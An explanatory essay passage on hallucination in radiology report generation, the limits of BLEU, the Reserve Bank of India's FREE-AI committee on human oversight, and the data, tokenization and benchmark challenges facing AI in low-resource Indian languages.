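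The radiologist in this example never mentioned fluid. The graph added it as a usual sign of the disease, and a patient with no fluid would get the same sentence. General knowledge about a disease is weak evidence about one patient, so the graph meant to ground the text can produce a hallucination, which the radiologist has to catch before signing.

A year later the group started from the image instead. Kale, Bhattacharyya and Jadhav (2023), in *Replace and Report*, used one network to tag a chest X-ray, another to turn the tags into sentences about abnormal findings, and a third to choose which of the 23 sentences in a normal report to replace with them. This design limits invention without a knowledge graph, because the text generator writes only about abnormalities and doctors have approved everything else in advance. The approved sentences can still be false. If the first network misses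 a collapsed lung, the report will state that there is "No evidence of pneumothorax".

### Word overlap and medical truth

Bhattacharyya's slides from August 2023 give scores for another of these radiology systems, which combined a knowledge graph with BART, a transformer that generates text. Its four-gram BLEU was 0.83, against 0.81 for BART-large without the graph. The Indian Navy's *AI Workshop Aug 2023* (2023) lists his lecture on 11 August, a day headed "Trust and Ethics of AI in Defence Domain". The BLEU scores, however, give little evidence of whether a doctor should trust the reports.

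BLEU measures how much of a program's output also occurs, word for word, in a reference text by a person. For runs of four words, the calculation is

p₄ = (four-word runs in the output that also occur in the reference) / (all four-word runs in the output)

Suppose the reference is "No evidence of focal or diffuse lesion is seen", and the program drops the first word. The output now means that the patient has a lesion, yet all five of its four-word runs occur in the reference, so p₄ is 1. Full BLEU combines the results for runs of one to four words and penalizes the output for being shorter than the reference, for a score of 0.88. A correct paraphrase, "The pancreas contains no lesions, focal or diffuse", shares no four-word run with the reference, so its p₄ is 0.

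The 2022 results show the same mismatch. On 170 descriptions of the pancreas, the template-filling system scored only 0.28 for four-word runs, but radiologists judged 80–85% of its descriptions correct. Kale and colleagues point out that overlap scores handle paraphrase badly. They also compared the meanings of the texts as vectors and found a similarity of 0.97. Like overlap scores, vectors can miss a reversed meaning, since a sentence and its negation share nearly all their words. A 0.02 lead in BLEU is therefore no evidence that the graph made the reports more accurate. To test that, radiologists would have to count the invented and missing findings in each system's reports.

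### The Reserve Bank committee

Unlike a hospital report, which a radiologist signs, a bank chatbot's answers may reach thousands of customers without anyone reading them. In December 2024 the Reserve Bank of India, the country's central bank, announced a committee on AI in finance. Bhattacharyya chaired it, and its seven other members included Ravindran. The committee's conclusions came out on 13 August 2025 in the Reserve Bank's *FREE-AI Committee Report*.

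The committee warns that generative models can hallucinate, leading to inaccurate assessments or misleading messages to customers, and that they are harder to explain and therefore to audit. It lists bias and hallucination as separate problems, whereas the 2024 tutorial had tried to connect them. The committee expects models trained on Indian regulations and financial law to give "precise, reliable, legally grounded" answers. That is optimistic, because training on a rule makes a model more likely to repeat it correctly, but the model can still garble it, and a customer can't tell unless the program also retrieves the rule and shows it.

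The committee wants institutions that deploy AI to understand its outcomes. Bhattacharyya had told Shaastra that people want explanations for decisions about their money. This is a higher standard, because a bank may understand a refusal that its customer does not. The committee partly addresses this by calling it desirable that customers can challenge AI decisions and seek clarification.

The committee also wants people to have the final authority and the power to override a system. Institutions may let AI act alone in routine or low-risk tasks, but medium- and high-risk uses need human oversight. The committee classes customer chatbots as medium-risk and credit decisions as high-risk. The institution remains liable whatever the level of automation.

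In a survey by the Reserve Bank of India, only 28% of the 127 institutions using or developing AI had people in the loop, 18% kept audit logs, and 15% used tools for interpreting a model's output. The committee suggests that staff regularly check a sample of decisions, perhaps 1%, to detect when a model is getting worse. This would catch a broad decline but few individual hallucinations. If a bank's system makes 10,000 decisions a day and ten of them rest on an invented fact, staff who check 100 a day will find one about every ten days.

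Human checkers also make mistakes. The five readers in the eye-movement study only had to compare one sentence with a short passage in front of them, yet their agreement score was 0.60, lower than the 0.67 for the annotators who labelled hyperbole and metaphor.

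## Language models and low-resource Indian languages

Hallucination also depends on the language of the question. In *Indic LLM Suite*, Khan and Khapra (2024) describe asking GPT-3.5 about Yercaud, a hill town in Tamil Nadu. It recognised the town when asked in English, but its answers to the same question in Hindi and Telugu were wildly inaccurate. A shortage of speakers can't explain the errors in Hindi, which has more than 500 million native speakers. A language is low-resource if it has little digital text, translated text or labelled data, however many people speak it.

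Kunchukuttan (2024), in *Building Multilingual NLP Datasets at scale*, compared English with Hindi, the best supplied of the Indian languages. (The slides carry a 2024 date but cite papers from 2025.)

| Data | English | Hindi | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia articles | 6 million | 150,000 | 40 |
| Translated sentence pairs | 500 million, with French | 1.5 million, with English | 333 |
| Tokens labelled for names | 200,000 | 40,000 | 5 |
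| Question–answer pairs | 100,000 | 4,600 | 22 |

These counts come from individual well-known collections, and the second row is out of date. AI4Bharat, Kunchukuttan's research group at IIT Madras, later found 232 million translated sentence pairs for Indian languages by searching the web.

Most Indian languages have far less training text than Hindi. Khan and Khapra's Sangraha, a very large collection of training text for Indian languages, has 34.5 billion tokens of Hindi, 14.6 million of Maithili and about 60,000 of Dogri. Maithili has over 13 million native speakers, so the collection has roughly one Maithili token per speaker. Developers train current LLMs on tens of trillions of tokens, most of them English. Many Indians write in English or Hindi even if they speak another language at home, and much of the material in other languages is in scanned books, broadcasts and conversations,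 which web crawlers miss.

### Four difficulties in one question

Scarce data is only one of the difficulties. *IndicDBBench* (Dawar, Karanth and colleagues, 2026) tested LLMs on questions about Indian government data, such as which districts in Chhattisgarh grew more than 828.55 kg of rice per hectare in 1970. The LLM has to turn each question into a database query, which a program runs to check the result. Each question comes in English, five Indian languages and Hinglish, the everyday mixture of Hindi and English.

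In Tamil, "in Chhattisgarh" is a single word, சத்தீஸ்கரில் (*Chattisgaril*). The ending *-il* means "in", and other endings would make it "of", "to" or "from" Chhattisgarh. This rich word formation worsens data scarcity, because mentions that would all use the same name in English are split among many forms in Tamil, some of which may never appear in a model's training data.

Tokenization creates another difficulty before the network receives the word. A tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, builds its vocabulary from strings that are frequent in its training text, which is mostly English. A computer stores the Tamil word as 12 characters of three bytes each, so a tokenizer that worked from bytes and had no Tamil strings in its vocabulary would cut it into 36 tokens. The English phrase takes only 15 bytes, and a vocabulary with common English strings reduces the number of tokens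 further. Real tokenizers have some Tamil strings in their vocabularies. In 2024, Khan and Khapra reported that Indian languages need up to four times as many tokens as English, and Dawar and colleagues measured an average of six times as many for Telugu. The extra tokens make a model slower and more expensive to use. Among six language variants, those that needed more tokens also tended to lose more accuracy, but six are too few to show that one caused the other.

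Mixing languages adds another difficulty. The Hinglish question ends "828.55 kg per hectare se zyada rice yield haasil kiya", with Hindi grammar around English nouns. Hindi has no standard spelling in Roman letters, so another writer might spell *zyada* as *jyada* or *zyaada*. Yet in this test, accuracy fell less in Hinglish than in Hindi or Telugu. Averaged over four models and three ways of prompting, it was 64.6% in English, 58.3% in Hinglish, 55.5% in Hindi and 51.8% in Telugu. The database has English column names, so a question that already contains "rice yield" needs less translation.

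### Bhattacharyya's statements on Indian languages

A slide in Bhattacharyya's August 2023 lecture links low BLEU scores for the Dravidian languages, the southern family that includes Tamil and Telugu, to their complex word forms. Part of the effect comes from BLEU itself, which measures word overlap. A program that writes "at Chhattisgarh" instead of "in Chhattisgarh" still gets one of two words right, but a program that makes the same mistake in Tamil, by putting the wrong ending on a single word, gets none. On the database questions, where word overlap doesn't matter, Tamil scored 8.3 points below English, and Hindi scored 9.1 below. Complex word forms therefore don't necessarily put a language further behind, at least when the model only has to read them.

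His other appearances were more hopeful. In July 2024 he spoke with Amith Singhee, the director of IBM Research India, for IBM's *AI Dialogues* (2024). According to IBM's summary, they discussed how the speed, variety and volume of India's multilingual data could help build powerful AI models. The summary of his interview with Sansad TV is just as hopeful, but neither summary quotes him. This talk of abundance is consistent with his specialism in scarce data, because India produces a great deal of speech and text but little of it is clean, labelled or translated.

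IIIT Bangalore (2024) announced that Bhattacharyya would give the keynote, *Low Resource Machine Translation of Indic Languages*, at a language-technology event on 11 December 2024. The abstract lists six techniques for machine translation with little data, and the talk was to include an analysis based on his group's published work. The abstract contains no scores and no claim that LLMs do badly in Indian languages.

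### The keynote's six techniques

Subwording splits rare words into more common pieces, such as *Chattisgar* and *-il*, so that a program can translate word forms that weren't in its training data. An algorithm usually chooses the pieces by frequency, without using grammar. When there is little text to count, it often splits words at points that don't match units of meaning.

A developer with few Hindi–Marathi translations can pivot through a third language, translating Hindi into English and then English into Marathi. However, errors build up over the two steps. If each step gets 90% of sentences right and the errors are independent, both steps succeed only 81% of the time. The pivot can also lose information. Hindi speakers say *kholo* when they tell a friend to open a door and *kholiye* when they ask a stranger, but English has only "open", which doesn't indicate how polite the Marathi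 should be. AI4Bharat has used the same idea to make training data, by pairing sentences in Indian languages that share an English translation. According to Kunchukuttan, this produced 83.7 million sentence pairs for 55 pairs of languages. The sentences in these pairs can also differ in politeness.

Phrase-table injection uses a table of phrases and their likely translations, as an older kind of translation system did. Developers add these phrase pairs to a neural network's training data as if they were short sentences. The pairs show explicitly how small units match, which the network might not learn from a few thousand long sentences. But if the table is built from those same sentences, it adds no new vocabulary. It also contains false pairs wherever the program that built it matched the wrong phrases, and a short phrase gives little context for choosing between two meanings of a word.

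Developers can also train on "translationese", material that people or machines have translated from a language with more text. Bhattacharyya studied this with Meet Doshi and Raj Dabre in a 2024 paper, *Do Not Worry if You Do Not Have Data*. Khan and Khapra used a program to translate the English Wikimedia sites into 14 Indian languages and then convert the results into Roman letters as well. Such text makes up 65% of Sangraha and 97% of its Assamese portion. It adds general knowledge, but often in stiff sentences that follow the English, and it contains nothing about local matters that the English pages omit. The languages with the least text, Dogri, Maithili and Konkani, received none of it. Khan and Khapra call translation far from ideal, but they say one has to start somewhere.

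Multilingual training puts several languages into one network so that a language with little data can benefit from a related language with more. Dabre, in *Advances in multilingual MT*, gives results for IndicBART, a model from AI4Bharat, not Bhattacharyya's group. Its developers tested it on Nepali and Sinhala, which it had not seen in pretraining, after converting the text to Devanagari, the script of Hindi, so that related words would look alike. Translation improved by 4–5 points on the 100-point BLEU scale. But related languages did not replace a language's own data. When the developers left Kannada and Punjabi out of fine-tuning, translation from those languages into English scored 4–5 points below a version fine-tuned on everything.

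In post-editing, a person corrects a machine translation, which is often faster than translating from scratch and also produces new training data. The editor must know both languages well and compare the translation with the original rather than just polish it. Native speakers who checked translations for Dawar and colleagues found a Bengali question that had reversed a sorting order and a Marathi one that had changed maize to sorghum, a mistake that someone reading only the Marathi would have had no reason to suspect.

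### Matching the method to the resources

In his 2023 slides, Bhattacharyya gives a rule for matching the LLM method to the resources available, from prompting through adapters and fine-tuning to full pretraining. Prompting leaves the model's weights unchanged and puts instructions, perhaps with a few examples, into the input. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that a developer trains while keeping the rest fixed, so a modest data set and modest hardware may be enough. Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight and needs more data and hardware. Pretraining starts from random weights and requires billions of tokens and a budget that few universities have.

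This advice is sensible for Hindi but not for the smallest languages. Prompting works only if the model has already learned the language, and its training data may include almost no Dogri. The other methods need more than 60,000 tokens, so a team with only that much text has to collect more first.

Pretraining on Indian text has not reliably given models an advantage, even where enough text is available. In *L3Cube-IndicQuest v2*, Jain, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked models 3,471 short questions about India. Gemma4 31B, a general model from Google, beat Sarvam 30B, which the Indian company Sarvam AI had pretrained on Indian-language text, in every Indian language they evaluated. Fine-tuning for one language can also give poor results. *MILU*, an earlier benchmark, tested 42 models on exam questions in 11 Indian languages. GPT-4o led with 74%, while models fine-tuned for a particular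 language scored barely above chance and below open multilingual models. This counts somewhat against the small single-language models Bhattacharyya had proposed to Analytics India Magazine, although he wanted each to do one narrow task rather than sit a broad exam.

A better result comes from the middle of his scale. In *Inspect India Evals* (2026), a comparison of five open models, the 24-billion-parameter Sarvam-M beat 32-billion-parameter models on Indian cultural knowledge. Sarvam AI built Sarvam-M by further training a general model from the French company Mistral.

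### What current models score

The language gap has nearly closed for exam-style questions in the largest Indian languages, at least for the best models. It persists in harder written tasks and is widest in speech.

The exam scores come from Global-MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions translated into 42 languages. Anthropic's *Multilingual support* lists Claude Fable 5.2 at 99.4% of its English score in Hindi and 99.2% in Bengali, and the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 at 96.6% and 95.4%. In an earlier version, which covered older models and used a different translation of the questions, Hindi ranged from 80.1% to 96.7% and Bengali from 72.9% to 95.2%.

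The gap was larger on the database test. On a sample of 500 questions, GPT-5.6 Luna scored 6.5 points lower in five Indian languages than in English, and Gemma 3 27B scored 18.6 points lower. Sarvam 105B, trained for Indian languages, scored 7.0 points lower, but it answered only 20% of the questions correctly in English.

Dawar and colleagues also tested whether models did as badly in other non-English languages. Given hints about which parts of the database to use, four models scored 1.7 points higher in Spanish, French and Italian than in English, and 2.2 points lower in Arabic, Chinese and Korean. With the same kind of prompt but a different sample of questions, scores in Indian languages were 10.4 points lower than in English. A non-Latin script alone therefore doesn't explain the gap. Poor translation doesn't seem to explain it either, because the gap was no smaller for the best-translated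 third of the questions. However, the questions follow templates, and real users may ask less tidy ones.

*IndicIFEval* (2026), which tests how well models follow instructions in 14 Indian languages, shows a similar pattern. Models did consistently better in English, but the gap was generally smaller for larger and more multilingual models.

On Jain and colleagues' questions about India, Gemma4 31B scored 66.9% in Hindi, 62.2% in English and 56.9% in Tamil. Its scores varied far more by subject than by language. In English, it scored 75.2% on commerce but only 38.1% on Indian sport, which was lower than its score on politics in Tamil.

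OpenAI built IndQA, a harder test of local knowledge, because top models were already scoring near the maximum on older multilingual tests. *Introducing IndQA* (2025) describes 2,278 questions that 261 Indian experts wrote directly in 12 languages, including English and Hinglish. Adda247 reports early scores of 34.9% for GPT-5 and 12.1% for GPT-4 Turbo. The scores are low partly because OpenAI kept only questions that most of its strongest models had failed. The questions differ between languages, so the test can track progress but can't compare a model's performance in Hindi with its performance in Telugu.

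Speech matters a great deal in India, where businesses depend on phone calls and voice messages, as ThePrint's *India's AI ambitions hinge on closing the country's vast language divide* (2026) describes. Researchers measure speech recognition by word error rate:

WER = (wrong words + missing words + added words) / (words actually spoken)

Added words can push it above 100%. *SraVaani 1.0* (2026) compares a new Indian system with three others:

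| Language | Gemini 3 Flash | Saaras v3 | IndicConformer | SraVaani 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 14.5% | 14.5% | 13.8% | 14.0% |
| Bengali | 24.7% | 25.0% | 22.7% | 19.8% |
| Kannada | 32.9% | 31.2% | 28.4% | 27.4% |
| Konkani | 80.9% | 57.3% | 53.5% | 54.7% |

The Konkani figures are rough because they come from only 11 minutes of audio. BLEU has the same problem with Kannada, a Dravidian language, as with Tamil, because it counts a long word as wrong even if only the ending is wrong.

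*Voice of India* (2026) uses a version of the measure that accepts variant spellings, and still no system had an error rate below 20% in all 15 languages. The best, Sarvam Audio, came close, with 20.9% in Bhojpuri and 24.8% in Maithili. Some companies don't offer the smaller languages. *Vimarsha* (2026) lists GPT-4o Transcribe as supporting 15 of the 22 languages in India's constitutional schedule, Amazon's service 10 and Deepgram's 6, while Gemini 3 Pro and the Indian systems support all 22.

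### Scale or curated data

Some of these results support the view that scale and transfer from English will close the gap. Through transfer, a model can learn a fact from English text and use it in Hindi. Claude's exam scores are hard to explain without substantial transfer, and Gemma's lead over Sarvam 30B suggests that a strong general model can make up for less specialised training.

In his December 2025 memorial lecture, Kunchukuttan called this transfer "still an open problem". The newest scores show that this judgment is largely out of date for exam knowledge in Hindi and Bengali, but his other arguments hold up better. He thinks current systems make too little use of the similarities among Indian languages. He wants developers to collect literature and folklore from PDFs and recordings, gather training data that reflects local viewpoints, and build benchmarks based on how Indians actually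 use AI. He is not a neutral judge, since he has spent his career building such data sets, but he credits large multilingual models with good results in languages that have little data. He objects to scale partly because it is expensive and Indian universities are very short of computing power.

The developers of the largest models have relied on more than scale. Anthropic compiled better training data in ten Indian languages, including Hindi and Bengali, and found that the data improved its models. The Claude scores are therefore evidence for both curated data and scale, but they don't show how much each contributed.

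The case for linguistic knowledge is weaker than the case for data. Developers have used such knowledge, for example by converting languages to a common script for IndicBART. Khan and Khapra also used it when they turned IndoWordNet, the dictionary Bhattacharyya's group had built, into about 74 million pairs of instructions and responses in 18 languages. This makes the linguists' work part of the training text, without a separate component for word senses. It is one way to keep linguistic knowledge in an LLM, but the number of pairs doesn't measure how much they improve the model.

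Transfer also can't supply knowledge that nobody has written down. Shaastra's *AI for India* (2026) describes Bimala Bari, a member of the Ho tribe in Jharkhand, who cooks the yellow flowers of the amaltas tree, called *hari ba* in Ho, with tomatoes. When asked for the recipe, an AI model mistook the name for *hari bhari subzi* and explained how to stir-fry vegetables. Karya, a company that gathers language data, has since recorded the dish with Bari's help. A larger model trained on the same web pages would probably have made the same mistake, because those pages didn't contain the recipe.
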